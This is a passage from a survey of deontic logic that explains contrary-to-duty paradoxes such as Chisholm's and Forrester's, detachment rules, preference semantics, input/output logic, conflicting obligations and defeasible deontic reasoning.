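| Jackson and Goble | depends on what would happen | depends on what would happen | valid |
| Cariani | fails if burning is a relevant option | fails for Procrastinate | valid |
| Hansson | depends on the preferences | depends on the preferences | valid |
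| Neighbourhood semantics, without extra conditions | invalid | invalid | valid |
| Truthmaker semantics | invalid | can be valid | invalid |

If we give up the replacement of equivalent sentences, we can no longer simplify a complicated rule by ordinary logic and assume that it still requires the same thing. Conditional commands raise a further difficulty. Someone told "If you borrow the car, return it by noon" can avoid breaking the command by never borrowing the car, but that doesn't seem to be the same as complying with it. Fine extends the theory to such commands in *Compliance and Command III*.

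## What ought to be done once a duty has been broken?

Some conditional duties apply only to people who have broken another duty. If you have hurt a friend, you ought to apologise, and if you return a library book late, you ought to pay the fine. Logicians call these *contrary-to-duty obligations*. Law and everyday morality contain many of them, because people often break their duties and it still matters what they do next. SDL can express that somebody has broken a duty, but it has no good way to express what that person ought to do next.

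### Chisholm's paradox

The philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed this in 1963 with four sentences about a man called Jones:

1. It ought to be that Jones goes to help his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming.
3. If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. He doesn't go.

The sentences in this story are consistent, and they seem to be independent, meaning none follows from the others. A good translation into symbols should preserve both features.

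Let g stand for "Jones goes" and t for "Jones tells them he is coming". Sentence 1 is Og and sentence 4 is ¬g. In each of sentences 2 and 3, O can govern either the whole conditional or only its second half, which gives four possible translations of the pair.

| Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 | Result in SDL |
|---|---|---|
| O(g → t) | ¬g → O¬t | The four sentences contradict each other |
| O(g → t) | O(¬g → ¬t) | 3 follows from 1 |
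| g → Ot | ¬g → O¬t | 2 follows from 4 |
| g → Ot | O(¬g → ¬t) | 2 follows from 4, and 3 from 1 |

The first translation is closest to Chisholm's wording. By Distribution, Og and O(g → t) imply Ot, so Jones ought to tell. By modus ponens, ¬g and ¬g → O¬t imply O¬t, so he ought not to tell, but SDL does not allow Ot and O¬t to both be true.

The other translations are consistent, but they make some of the sentences redundant. If Jones goes in every acceptable world, "if he doesn't go, he doesn't tell" is true in all of them because its antecedent is false. For the same reason, it also ought to be that if he doesn't go, he *does* tell. Similarly, g → Ot is true because Jones doesn't go, but so is g → O¬t. These formulas therefore can't express what Chisholm's sentences mean, since they remain true when their consequents are reversed.

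The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* gives several reasons why dropping the law against conflicting obligations doesn't help. We could still derive that Jones ought to tell and ought not to tell, although the story doesn't seem to put him in a dilemma. Under SDL's other laws, this conflict would also make everything obligatory.

Another problem is the *pragmatic oddity*. Suppose you promise on Monday to help a friend on Friday, and you break the promise. You ought to keep your promise, and since you don't, you ought to apologise on Saturday. SDL lets us combine these into a single duty to keep your promise and apologise for not keeping it. In Jones's case, combining Og with O¬t gives O(g & ¬t), so he ought to turn up without telling anyone, which sentence 2 was meant to rule out. The third translation in the table is consistent but still has this consequence.

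### Two kinds of detachment

Most deontic logicians concluded that sentence 3 needs something that SDL lacks. Let O(q|p) mean "if p, it ought to be that q", without assuming that we can build it from O and the material conditional. We now need to know when we can *detach* the duty from its condition, meaning when we can infer Oq. There are two natural rules:

- **Factual detachment:** from O(q|p) and p, infer Oq.
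- **Deontic detachment:** from O(q|p) and Op, infer Oq.

Factual detachment is the inference from "you ought to close the window if it rains" and "it is raining" to "you ought to close the window." Deontic detachment is the inference from "Jones ought to go" and "Jones ought to tell if he goes" to "Jones ought to tell."

We can't accept both rules without limit. If we write sentences 2 and 3 as O(t|g) and O(¬t|¬g), deontic detachment leads from Og to Ot, and factual detachment leads from ¬g to O¬t. This is the same contradiction as before, so a new symbol for conditional duties does not solve the paradox by itself. Loewer and Belzer, in *Dyadic Deontic Detachment*, observe that logicians have responded to the paradox with two quite different conditional operators, and that each captures only part of how "ought" behaves.

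Those who keep factual detachment usually analyse O(q|p) as "if p, then Oq", with a stronger "if" than the material conditional. For example, "if Jones goes, he ought to tell" might mean that he ought to tell in the possible world most like ours in which he goes. Read this way, the sentence doesn't follow from the fact that he stays at home, as it would with the material conditional. Mott's *On Chisholm's paradox* discusses this approach and the idea behind it, that what we ought to do depends on the best world we can reach from here, not on a perfect one.

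On this view, Jones ought not to tell, and deontic detachment fails because the duty to tell holds only in ideal circumstances. Andrew Jones and Ingmar Pörn therefore distinguished what ideally ought to be from what actually ought to be. The Jones in the example ideally ought to go, but he actually ought not to tell. Without this kind of distinction, the two duties would again combine into a duty to go without telling.

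Another compromise treats deontic detachment as a rule with exceptions. According to McNamara and Prakken, Donald Nute proposed that the rule holds unless there is evidence that the person has violated the first duty. Willer's *Dynamic Thoughts on Ifs and Oughts* also denies that we must choose between the detachment rules. It offers a theory of meaning in which new information can overturn earlier conclusions about what ought to be.

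### The gentle murder

In 1984, James Forrester published a case that is harder for defenders of factual detachment:

1. Smith ought not to kill his mother.
2. If Smith kills his mother, he ought to kill her gently.
3. Smith kills his mother.

Let k be "Smith kills his mother" and m "Smith kills her gently". The contradiction takes three steps:

1. Om, by factual detachment, since he kills her.
2. Ok, by Inheritance, since killing her gently implies killing her.
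3. This contradicts O¬k, the first sentence.

Chisholm's contradiction needed both kinds of detachment, but Forrester's needs only the factual kind, together with Inheritance. Some solutions to Chisholm's paradox don't work for Forrester's. We can't say that one duty replaces the other over time, because the killing and the gentle killing happen at the same moment. It is also hard to believe that Smith's duty not to kill his mother is merely ideal.

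van der Torre and Tan (2000), in *Two-Phase Deontic Logic*, review several ways out. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong suggested that the second duty concerns only the manner of the killing. There is an event that is a killing, and *that event* ought to be gentle, which doesn't imply that there ought to be a killing. Lou Goble took the paradox as a reason to reject Inheritance, so that Om no longer implies Ok.

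Both proposals remove the contradiction, but Goble's leaves Smith with a duty to kill his mother gently. He has this duty only because he is going to kill her, which he could still decide not to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that if he must not kill her, he must not kill her gently or while dancing either. It seems wrong that an avoidable crime could make a slightly less horrible crime obligatory.

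### Ranking the possible worlds

Those who give up factual detachment usually treat O(q|p) as a single two-place operator, much as the conditional probability of q given p is not the probability of an "if" sentence. The logic of such operators is called *dyadic* deontic logic. *Preference Semantics for Hansson-type Dyadic Deontic Logic* traces the usual interpretation back to Sven Danielsson in 1968 and Bengt Hansson in 1969. We rank all possible worlds from better to worse, and then:

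O(q|p) is true if q is true in all the best worlds where p is true.

An unconditional duty Oq is a duty given any tautology, so q must be true in the best of all worlds. David Lewis applies this idea in *Semantic analyses for dyadic deontic logic* to a case like the Good Samaritan's, where the duty to help holds only given that the robbery has happened.

Here is a ranking for Jones:

| Rank | World |
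|---|---|
| 1 (best) | He goes and tells |
| 2 | He stays and is silent |
| 3 | He stays and tells |
| 4 (worst) | He goes and is silent |

All three norms are true. In the best world, Jones goes, so he ought to go. The better of the two worlds where he goes is the one where he tells, so if he goes, he ought to tell. The better of the two where he stays is the one where he is silent, so if he stays, he ought not to tell. None of this depends on which world is actual, so the norms remain consistent even if Jones stays at home.

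The norms are also independent. For each one, there is a ranking that makes it false and the other two true.

| Ranking, from best to worst | He ought to go | If he goes, he ought to tell | If he stays, he ought not to tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| go and tell; stay silent; stay and tell; go silently | true | true | true |
| stay silent; go and tell; stay and tell; go silently | false | true | true |
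| go silently; go and tell; stay silent; stay and tell | true | false | true |
| go and tell; stay and tell; stay silent; go silently | true | true | false |

Forrester's case works the same way. Suppose the best worlds are those where Smith doesn't kill his mother, followed by those where he kills her gently, and then by those where he kills her brutally. Then he ought not to kill her, and if he does, he ought to do it gently. Neither claim implies that he ought to kill her.

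The ranking doesn't show how likely each outcome is. It also doesn't specify what makes one world better than another, or whether calling a world "better" is really just describing what someone wants.

### Why duties don't carry over to every condition

A conditional duty may no longer hold when we add something to its condition. In an example from McNamara and Prakken, I ought to let you use my salt shaker if you ask, but it doesn't follow that I ought to let you use it if you ask and I know that it contains poison. The salt is harmless in the best-ranked worlds where you ask, so those worlds don't determine what I ought to do when it is poisoned.

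The inference that fails here, from O(q|p) to O(q|p & r), is called *strengthening the antecedent*. We can't just restrict it to cases where the duty could still be fulfilled. Van der Torre and Tan show that this still leads to a contradiction in Forrester's case if we also keep Inheritance:

1. O¬k. (Smith ought not to kill his mother.)
2. O¬m, by Inheritance, since not killing her implies not killing her gently.
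3. O(¬m|k), by strengthening, since he could kill her without doing it gently.
4. This conflicts with O(m|k), the duty to be gentle if he kills her.

Line 3 effectively requires a murderer to be brutal, and we derived it from the ban on murder. Van der Torre and Tan block line 3 by fixing the order of the steps. We may strengthen the condition before we weaken the duty, but not afterwards.

The ranking account also blocks line 3, because it doesn't guarantee strengthening. But it would be alarming if "Smith ought not to kill" didn't imply that he ought not to kill in the morning. To get this conclusion, we have to assume that it is morning in some of the best worlds. The best morning worlds are then among the best worlds of all, and Smith kills nobody in those.

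Exceptions cause a related problem, which John Horty illustrates with table manners. You ought not to eat with your fingers, but if you are served asparagus, you ought to. In the best worlds, then, you don't eat with your fingers. If you were served asparagus in one of them, it would also be among the best worlds in which you are served asparagus, and in those you do eat with your fingers. So you are not served asparagus in any of the best worlds, which implies that you ought not to be served it.

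This form of argument works when the second norm is about a violation. If cottages must have no fence, but a cottage with a dog must have one, that may well suggest there shouldn't be a dog. But the asparagus rule states an exception to the rule against eating with your fingers, and a single ranking of worlds doesn't distinguish exceptions from violations. *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics (Extended Version)* (Parent, 2026) therefore adds a second ranking, of how normal each world is. Eating asparagus with your fingers then counts as no worse than having no asparagus and keeping your fingers clean, because the more specific rule suspends the general one.

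### When facts release a duty

In the ranking account, deontic detachment is valid. If p is true in all the best worlds, then the best p-worlds are the best worlds, so anything that ought to be the case given p also ought to be the case without qualification. Jones ought to go, and if he goes he ought to tell his neighbours he is coming, so he ought to tell them. Factual detachment is invalid. Jones stays at home, and if he stays he ought not to tell them, but it doesn't follow that he ought not to tell them.

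This result is defensible because Jones can't escape a duty just by planning to neglect it. If he can still go, he ought to go and to phone to say he is on his way. But once it is too late to go, it would be strange to insist that he ought to make that call. It would also be unclear what conditional duties were for if we could never conclude that one applies once its condition is met.

The usual repair is to allow factual detachment only when the condition is *settled*, meaning that nobody can do anything about it any more. With □p for "it is settled that p", the rule is:

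(□p & O(q|p)) → Oq

We can build this into the ranking by considering only the worlds that are still possible. Once it is too late for Jones to go, only the worlds where he stays remain. He is silent in the better of these, so he ought not to tell.

This works particularly well for the promise. On Monday, you ought to keep it. By the end of Friday, it is settled that you haven't kept it, so on Saturday you ought to apologise. There is no time at which you ought both to keep the promise and to apologise, so the pragmatic oddity disappears.

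But the original duty disappears as well. After Friday, you don't keep your promise in any open world, so it is false that you ought to keep it and trivially true that you ought not to. We can exclude such empty duties by requiring that it be possible both to fulfil and to violate a duty. To explain why you owe an apology, however, we also need a record that you had a duty on Monday, and a logic that only describes present duties doesn't supply one.

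Chisholm's own example is harder to solve. Jones has to tell his neighbours he is coming before he sets out, when he could still go. He may have decided not to, but McNamara and Prakken point out that a decision doesn't make anything unalterable, since people can change their minds. The rule therefore still implies that Jones ought to tell them, though a friend who knew he wasn't going might reasonably advise him not to.

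José Carmo and Andrew Jones responded by distinguishing facts that are fixed whatever anyone decides from facts that are fixed only given what people have decided. Each kind has its own "ought". If you have decided to break your promise, you ideally ought to keep it and not apologise, but you actually ought to apologise.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that "ought" doesn't seem to have two meanings here and that, if it did, we would still need to know which one should guide action. You can't follow both, because one requires keeping the promise without apologising and the other requires apologising. Treating decisions as settled facts also causes a problem. If Smith has firmly decided to kill his mother, it seems to follow that he actually ought to kill her gently, the same conclusion that made factual detachment look wrong.

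### "If" as a restriction

Many philosophers also objected that the two-place operator doesn't explain why we use the words "if" and "ought" to state conditional obligations. "If Jones stays, he ought to be silent" looks like an ordinary combination of the two words, but if O(q|p) is a single idiom, its meaning doesn't come from theirs. Linguists in particular want a theory on which the meaning of a sentence depends on the meanings of its parts.

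The linguist Angelika Kratzer offered such a theory, which she first published in English in *Conditional Necessity and Possibility* (1979). She argued that "if" restricts the possibilities that another word in the sentence applies to, rather than connecting two complete sentences.

David Lewis had made a similar observation about words like "usually". "Usually, if it rains, the train is late" means that the train is late on most rainy days. With "if" read as the material conditional, the sentence would mean that on most days, either it doesn't rain or the train is late. In a dry country, that would be true even if the train were punctual every time it rained.

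On Kratzer's account, the context supplies a set of relevant worlds and a ranking of them, and words like "must" and "ought" depend on both. *The Lost Pillar of Deontic Modality* (Zvolenszky 2007) states the basic definition, though it criticizes Kratzer's treatment of deontic conditionals. "It must be that p" is true if p is true in all the relevant worlds that come closest to the standard set by the ranking, and "It can be that p" is true if p is true in at least one of them.

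To evaluate an "ought" with an if-clause, we remove the worlds where the clause is false and then look for the best of those that remain. For "Jones ought to go", which has no if-clause, we consider all four of Jones's worlds and find that he goes in the best one. For "if Jones doesn't go, he ought to be silent", we remove the two worlds where he goes and find that he is silent in the better of the other two.

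This gives the same result as O(¬t|¬g), but it also explains that result using the ordinary "ought" and the same "if" as in the sentence about trains. It is therefore a good answer to the objection that conditional obligation is an unexplained idiom.

Kratzer's account doesn't settle the disputes about which inferences are valid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it differs little from the two-place operator in this respect. On both, for instance, it is trivially true that if Smith kills his mother, he ought to kill her. Won argues in *Chisholm's Paradox Revisited* that theories based on rankings still struggle to represent contrary-to-duty obligations, contrary to the common belief that they avoid the paradox.

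Kratzer may also have had no need to deny that "if" connects sentences. Boylan argues in *How Conditionals Restrict* that a conditional can restrict the worlds that "ought" applies to and still be an operator in its own right.

Saint Croix and Thomason, in *Chisholm's Paradox and Conditional Oughts*, think the paradox has no single solution because it combines several problems. One is how to represent conditional "oughts", and another is that unconditional "oughts" depend on context. This seems right about Jones, since "He ought to tell them" is true if we consider everything he could do, and false if we take it for granted that he won't go.

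### Norms as pairs

All of these theories give conditional obligations truth values. David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre wanted a logic for people who think that norms have none, and in 2000 they introduced *input/output logic*. *What is Input/Output Logic?* (Makinson and van der Torre, 2003) explains it. A norm is a pair (a, x), which means that in situation a, x ought to be the case. The pair isn't a sentence and is neither true nor false. The logic takes facts as input and gives obligations as output.

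The simplest version has three steps:

1. Take the facts and everything they logically imply.
2. Find every norm whose first part is among these, and collect the second parts.
3. Add everything that the collected sentences logically imply.

Facts don't automatically become obligations. If the only norm is (a, x) and the input is a, the output contains x but not a. This avoids the result that if Smith kills his mother, he ought to kill her.

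Other versions allow more reasoning. Suppose you ought to take the car when it rains and also when it snows, and we know only that it is raining or snowing. In one version, but not in the simplest, it follows that you ought to take the car. Another version, called *reusable* output, uses obligations as if they were facts to derive further obligations.

Chisholm's norms become three pairs, where ⊤ is a tautology and stands for "in any situation":

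(⊤, g), (g, t), (¬g, ¬t)

If the input is empty, the simple version outputs only that Jones ought to go. The reusable version takes that output, g, as a new input and adds that he ought to tell. Reusing outputs therefore allows deontic detachment, while the simple version already allows factual detachment.

If Jones doesn't go, the input is ¬g. The simple version then outputs g and ¬t, so Jones ought to go and not tell, which is the pragmatic oddity again. The reusable version outputs a contradiction, and therefore every formula.

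*Constraints for Input/Output Logics* (2001) deals with this by using only the largest sets of norms whose output is consistent with the input. Steen (2025) works through Jones's case in *A Reduction of Input/Output Logics to SAT*. Any set that contains (⊤, g) outputs g, which contradicts the input that he doesn't go, so we remove that norm. The other two norms can stay, and they output only ¬t.

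| Input | Simple output | Reusable output | Reusable output with the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | go | go and tell | go and tell |
| Jones doesn't go | go, and don't tell | everything | don't tell |

The constraint gives sensible advice, but the broken duty disappears, as it does in the account based on settled facts. Steen notes that such duties are in principle still in force, although they are missing from the output. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) similarly requires obligations to be consistent with the facts in the case of a manager who ought to review a budget and ought not to submit it for approval without reviewing it.

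One of Makinson and van der Torre's own doubts is whether the constraint should apply to facts that people can still change. If a cottage must not have a dog and has one, we may want the output to include an obligation to remove the dog. They suggest that the constraint may be right only when the input cannot be changed, which brings back the question of what counts as settled.

Another doubt is that the results depend on how the norms are worded. Suppose one norm forbids a fence or a dog, another requires a fence and a warning sign if there is a dog, and there is a dog. The constraint removes the first norm, so the owner ought to put up a fence and a sign. But if the first norm is split into two, one against fences and one against dogs, only the norm against dogs conflicts with the facts. The norm against fences remains and conflicts with the norm that requires one. There are now two largest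 consistent sets of norms, one forbidding a fence and the other requiring it. If we accept only what both sets require, the owner has no duty to put up a fence. It is hard to see why the owner's duties should depend on whether the legislator wrote one prohibition or two.

Parent has now shown how to translate the part of the two-ranking system that deals with obligation into constrained input/output logic. This suggests that ranking worlds and listing norms are less different approaches than they once seemed.

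Treating norms as pairs still limits what we can express. A pair isn't a sentence, so we can't put "not" in front of it or join it to a fact with "or". We can observe that the output doesn't contain a duty to tell, but we can't use "it is not the case that if Jones goes, he ought to tell" as a premise. Nor can we write "either today is a holiday or Jones ought to be at work".

Norms about other norms are also a problem. The rule "if Jones ought to go and doesn't, he ought to apologise" can't be written as a pair, because the first part of a pair can mention only facts, not what Jones ought to do. Reusable output doesn't help, because it treats an obligation to go as if Jones had gone. In SDL, a condition can contain "ought", and one "ought" can even appear inside another, as in O(Op → p).

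Makinson and van der Torre accept this limitation deliberately, because they think it was a mistake to apply words like "not" to norms as if they were statements. But people do reason with mixed sentences of this kind, as the examples from Geach and von Wright showed. To capture that reasoning, input/output logic needs a second language for reporting which obligations a set of norms yields, and an account of how "not", "or" and "if" work in it.

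## What follows when obligations conflict?

Chisholm's Jones could have met all his obligations by going to his neighbours and telling them he was coming, but some people have obligations they can't all meet. Suppose you promise Ann that you will meet her this afternoon and then, distracted, promise Ben that you won't. If promises create obligations, you ought to meet Ann and you ought not to meet her. If a stands for "you meet Ann", these obligations are Oa and O¬a, which contradict each other in SDL because of its law against conflicts.

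Dropping that law is not enough, because SDL's other laws then make everything obligatory. Let q be any sentence, such as "you rob a bank".

1. Oa, because of the promise to Ann.
2. O¬a, because of the promise to Ben.
3. O(a ∨ q), by Inheritance from line 1.
4. O((a ∨ q) & ¬a), by combining lines 3 and 2.
5. Oq, by Inheritance, since (a ∨ q) & ¬a implies q.

Logicians call this result *deontic explosion*. If you made a promise that conflicted with another obligation, you would be obliged to do everything, including both robbing a bank and not robbing it. Nair points out in *Consequences of Reasoning with Conflicting Obligations* that people who reasoned this way could no longer distinguish what ought to be from what need not be. If we can't reason sensibly about conflicting obligations, we have a motive to deny that they exist.

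### Are there real dilemmas?

The philosopher W. D. Ross (not the Alf Ross of the letter) distinguished *prima facie* duties from duties all things considered. A promise creates a prima facie duty, which a more important duty can override. In a case from E. J. Lemmon, I ought to meet you for lunch, but I also ought to rush my choking child to hospital. Everyone agrees that the child comes first. On W. D. Ross's view, taking the child to hospital is my only duty all things considered, and SDL can be the logic of all-things-considered duties.

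Letting the stronger duty prevail works less well when neither is stronger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* gives the example of Agamemnon, who ought to save his daughter and ought to lead the Greek troops to Troy. Perhaps one of these duties prevails and he doesn't know which. That is harder to believe of someone who can save either of two drowning identical twins but not both. A follower of W. D. Ross can answer that the rescuer's only duty all things considered is to save one twin or the other.

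Lemmon, Bernard Williams, Bas van Fraassen and Ruth Barcan Marcus defended the possibility of real dilemmas. In 1965, Williams compared conflicting duties with conflicting beliefs. When we discover that two of our beliefs can't both be true, we have a reason to give one up. When we can't fulfil two duties, we still seem bound by the one we neglect, and we may rightly regret neglecting it. But if I miss lunch with you because my child needs me, I also owe you an apology, even though my duty to my child clearly prevailed. So regret shows that the neglected duty still mattered, but it doesn't show that it was a duty all things considered.

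*The Moral Theory Behind Moral Dilemmas* summarises a different argument, by Thomas Nagel. He argued that value has several sources, which we can't always compare, so sometimes there may be no answer to which duty prevails.

Marcus argued in 1980 that a dilemma doesn't show that the moral code behind it is inconsistent. In a simple card game where black cards beat red ones and high cards beat low ones, the rules give no winner when a red ace meets a black two, but that pairing never comes up in some possible games. Similarly, people can obey the rule "keep your promises" perfectly in many possible circumstances, even though you can't obey it this afternoon.

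### "Ought" implies "can"

The best-known argument against dilemmas relies on the principle that "ought" implies "can" and on SDL's law for combining two duties into one, which philosophers call *agglomeration*. For the twins, the argument goes as follows.

1. You ought to save the first twin, and you ought to save the second.
2. You can't save both.
3. By agglomeration, you ought to save both.
4. Since "ought" implies "can", you can save both, which contradicts line 2.

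Anyone who believes in dilemmas must reject one of the principles. Williams rejected agglomeration. This seems the better choice for the twins, because the rescuer can fulfil each duty separately, and the impossible duty appears only when we combine them. Beirlaen, in *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought*, agrees with Williams that moral conflicts are possible but thinks rejecting every use of agglomeration is too crude. He proposes making agglomeration conditional on "ought implies can".

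The argument also shows that obligations can conflict without having the form Oa and O¬a. For example, a person may have a duty to save each of two twins but be able to save only one, even though saving both is logically possible. Lou Goble reduces such cases to direct conflicts. If saving the first twin makes it impossible to save the second, then the duty to save the first implies a duty not to save the second, and vice versa. Meheus, Beirlaen and Van De Putte, in *Avoiding Deontic Explosion by Contextually Restricting Aggregation*, object that this loses information, because we can no longer tell from the two direct conflicts that the rescues exclude each other.

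They add a case that Goble's reduction doesn't cover. Bob has separately promised John and Peter invitations to his birthday party. He has also promised his girlfriend not to invite them both, because they quarrel about everything. Bob can keep any two of these promises, so no two of them conflict, but he can't keep all three.

### Three ways to stop the explosion

The 2024 paper *Handling irresolvable conflicts in the Semantic Web* lists three requirements that Goble set for a logic of conflicting obligations. Such a logic must treat conflicts as consistent, must not make everything obligatory, and must explain why certain ordinary arguments seem valid. The last requirement is the hardest to meet.

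The standard test is a puzzle that van Fraassen raised in 1973, usually told in Horty's version. Smith's country requires him to fight in the army or perform alternative public service. His religion forbids him to fight. It seems to follow that he ought to perform public service:

O(f ∨ s) and O¬f, therefore Os

These two duties don't conflict, since Smith can fulfil both by serving. But the inference has the same form as the last steps of the explosion. The only difference is that Smith's country required him to fight or serve, whereas we derived "meet Ann or rob a bank" from a promise to meet Ann.

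**Limiting agglomeration.** In Goble's logic P, there can be several standards of what is acceptable, and Op is true if at least one of them requires p. One standard can require you to meet Ann and another can require you not to, but no standard requires both, so the conflict doesn't make everything obligatory. However, Smith's inference fails in P.

| Standard | Acceptable outcomes |
|---|---|
| The law | Smith fights, or he serves |
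| His religion | Smith serves, or he stays at home |

Suppose the law requires a man to fight or do alternative service, and his religion forbids him to fight. Neither requirement alone obliges him to do alternative service, but doing it is the only way to satisfy both.

We could instead combine duties only when they are compatible, as Smith's are. But "meet Ann or rob a bank" and "don't meet Ann" are also compatible, since you could rob a bank without meeting Ann. Almost everything then becomes obligatory again. If we combine duties only when fulfilling both is permitted, everything permitted becomes obligatory once there is a single conflict. Meheus and colleagues report Goble's conclusion that any such condition on the two duties has a similar result, because whatever satisfies the condition becomes obligatory.

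van der Torre and Tan solve this by fixing the order of the steps, as they did for the gentle murder. We may combine duties first and weaken the result afterwards, but not the other way round. Smith's argument combines his two duties and then drops the part about not fighting, so it is valid. The explosion weakens "meet Ann" to "meet Ann or rob a bank" before combining it with anything, so it is not. The price is that we need two kinds of obligation, one for premises and one for conclusions, and we can't combine a weakened conclusion with further duties.

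**Limiting Inheritance.** In some of Goble's later systems, we can infer Oq from Op only if p implies q and p is permitted. Meeting Ann is forbidden, so we can't infer that you ought to meet her or rob a bank. The restriction also blocks Smith's argument, unless we add the premise that he may serve without fighting. That premise is plausible, but in a complicated code it may be hard to know which permissions we can safely assume. If we can still combine duties freely, your promises create a duty to both meet Ann and not meet her, which nobody can fulfil.

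**Changing negation.** *Paraconsistent* logics give up the classical rule that a contradiction implies everything. One way to interpret them is to include impossible worlds, in which both a and ¬a can be true. Keeping both your promises then requires such a world, but it doesn't require you to rob a bank. Coniglio and Peron study several such logics, only some of which tolerate contradictory obligations. However, in these logics f ∨ s and ¬f no longer imply s. In a world where Smith both fights and doesn't fight, both premises are true even if he doesn't serve.

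All three approaches also affect duties that have nothing to do with the conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds two duties to a pair of conflicting promises. You ought to visit Tom, and it ought to be that if you visit him, you give him a letter from Jane. You can fulfill both duties whichever promise you keep, yet all three approaches block the conclusion that you ought to give Tom the letter.

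Nair proves that no ordinary logic can avoid this kind of loss. In an ordinary logic, extra premises never invalidate an argument (*monotonicity*), and we can use anything we have derived as a premise (*cut*). Suppose a logic with both properties accepts Smith's inference and the step from Oa to O(a ∨ q). From Oa and O¬a, we can derive O(a ∨ q), use it as a premise alongside O¬a, and conclude Oq. So we must give up one of these inferences, give up one of the two properties, or accept the explosion.

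### Rules with priorities

Horty gives up the requirement that extra premises never remove a conclusion. He represents norms as *default rules*, which support a conclusion unless something prevents them. As *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2024) explains, his theory has three parts: a set of facts, a set of rules of the form X → Y, and an ordering that gives some rules priority over others. The arrow means that X is a reason for Y and is not a material conditional.

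We then look for a set of rules that an ideal reasoner could accept together. Given a set of accepted rules, we ask three questions about each rule.

- Is it *triggered*? It is if its condition follows from the facts together with the conclusions of the accepted rules.
- Is it *conflicted*? It is if the facts and those conclusions contradict its own conclusion.
- Is it *defeated*? It is if a triggered rule with higher priority contradicts it, given the facts.

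Roughly, a set of rules is a *proper scenario* if it contains exactly the rules that are triggered and neither conflicted nor defeated. What ought to be the case depends on what the rules in proper scenarios require.

*A logic for default deontic reasoning* includes an example with two rules about a dog called Fido, and we can add a third. Rule 2 has priority over Rule 1, and Rule 3 has priority over both.

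| Rule | If | Then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fido is a dog | you ought not to kill Fido |
| 2 | Fido is a dog and is attacking a child | you ought to kill Fido |
| 3 | you can safely pull Fido away from the child | you ought not to kill Fido |

Suppose we know only that Fido is a dog. Only Rule 1 is triggered, so you ought not to kill him.

Now we learn that Fido is attacking a child, which triggers Rule 2 as well. The set containing only Rule 1 is no longer a proper scenario, because Rule 2 defeats Rule 1. The set containing both rules isn't proper either, because the two rules contradict each other. The set containing only Rule 2 is proper, because Rule 2 is triggered, nothing in the set contradicts it, and no triggered rule outranks it. It follows that you ought to kill Fido, and we must withdraw the earlier conclusion that you ought not to.

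If we then learn that you can safely pull him away, Rule 3 defeats Rule 2, and once again you ought not to kill him. All the earlier facts are still true. Rule 1 remains defeated, because Rule 2 is still triggered and still outranks it, but Rule 3 is enough to support the conclusion.

In Horty's work, the priorities among rules can be fixed in advance or determined by other rules, and *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) describes both versions. In the second, a hospital might have a rule that its safety rules outrank its privacy rules during an epidemic.

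When no rule has priority, there may be several proper scenarios. Your promises produce two, one in which you meet Ann and one in which you don't. A review of Horty's *Reasons as Defaults* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes two ways to derive obligations from such scenarios. On the first, something ought to be if at least one scenario supports it. You then ought to meet Ann and also ought not to meet her, but you have no obligation to rob a bank, because neither scenario includes that. On the second, more cautious approach, something ought to be only if every scenario supports it. The rescuer then has a duty to save one twin or the other, but no duty to save either one in particular.

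Those who believe in dilemmas can therefore choose the first approach, and followers of W. D. Ross can choose the second. Both approaches give the right answer about Smith, because his two rules are compatible and so there is just one proper scenario, in which he serves.

### Beating every opposing rule

Donald Nute and Guido Governatori developed *defeasible deontic logic*, which also uses rules and priorities but doesn't require us to search for acceptable sets of rules. To prove that p ought to be, we need a rule in favour of p whose condition is met. We must also show that every rule for the opposite conclusion either fails to apply or is weaker than an applicable rule in favour of p.

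In the final version of Fido's case, Rules 1 and 3 are both against killing him, and only Rule 2 opposes them. Rule 3 is stronger than Rule 2, so the conclusion that he should not be killed stands. The proof doesn't have to start from the rule that defeats the opposing one. We could start from Rule 1, which is weaker than Rule 2, and use Rule 3 to defeat Rule 2.

If two opposing rules apply and neither is stronger, neither conclusion follows, so you have no proven duty either to meet Ann or to stay away from her. This avoids both contradiction and explosion, but it may be too cautious. If you promised both things, you would owe somebody an apology whichever promise you kept, and the absence of a proven duty doesn't explain why.

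These methods work only if we can tell which rules oppose each other, and norms can conflict even when they are worded differently. A requirement to paint a door red conflicts with a ban on painting it, because nobody can paint a door red without painting it. *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts* (2024) uses Inheritance to detect such conflicts. This seems safer than using Inheritance to derive new duties, since nobody could excuse burning a letter by pointing out that two norms conflict.

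### Assuming that there is no conflict

*Adaptive logics* keep SDL's laws but stop applying some of them to duties that turn out to conflict. Meheus and colleagues start from an extension of Goble's logic P with two kinds of obligation. A prima facie obligation holds by at least one standard, and an actual obligation holds by every standard. Their logic treats every prima facie obligation as actual until the premises rule this out.

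They illustrate this with Johnson, who has three prima facie duties:

- to pay taxes, and to fight in the army or perform alternative service
- not to pay taxes and not to fight
- to pay taxes or donate to charity

Each line of a proof records the assumptions on which it depends. Simplified, a proof about Johnson might go like this.

1. He actually ought not to fight. (We assume that this duty is not in conflict.)
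2. He actually ought to fight or serve. (We assume the same of this duty.)
3. So he actually ought to serve.
4. He actually ought to pay taxes. (We assume the same again.)
5. But he also has a prima facie duty not to pay taxes, so the assumption in line 4 was wrong, and we withdraw that line.

The conflict over taxes also prevents us from concluding that he ought to donate to charity, because that argument would need an actual duty not to pay taxes. We can still conclude that he ought to serve, even though the norms that support this conclusion conflict over taxes.

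Now suppose Johnson's girlfriend convinces him that he ought not to perform alternative service either. He can no longer fulfil all three of his duties: to fight or perform alternative service, not to fight, and not to perform alternative service. We must therefore withdraw lines 1 to 3 as well.

This logic gives the same results as SDL when no obligations conflict, and it doesn't require anyone to find conflicts beforehand. But its results can depend on how we translate duties into symbols. In one of Horty's examples, you ought to visit and notify your parents, and you ought to visit and notify your spouse's parents, but you can't visit both couples. If we write each duty as a simple conjunction, it follows that you ought to notify both, including the couple you won't visit.

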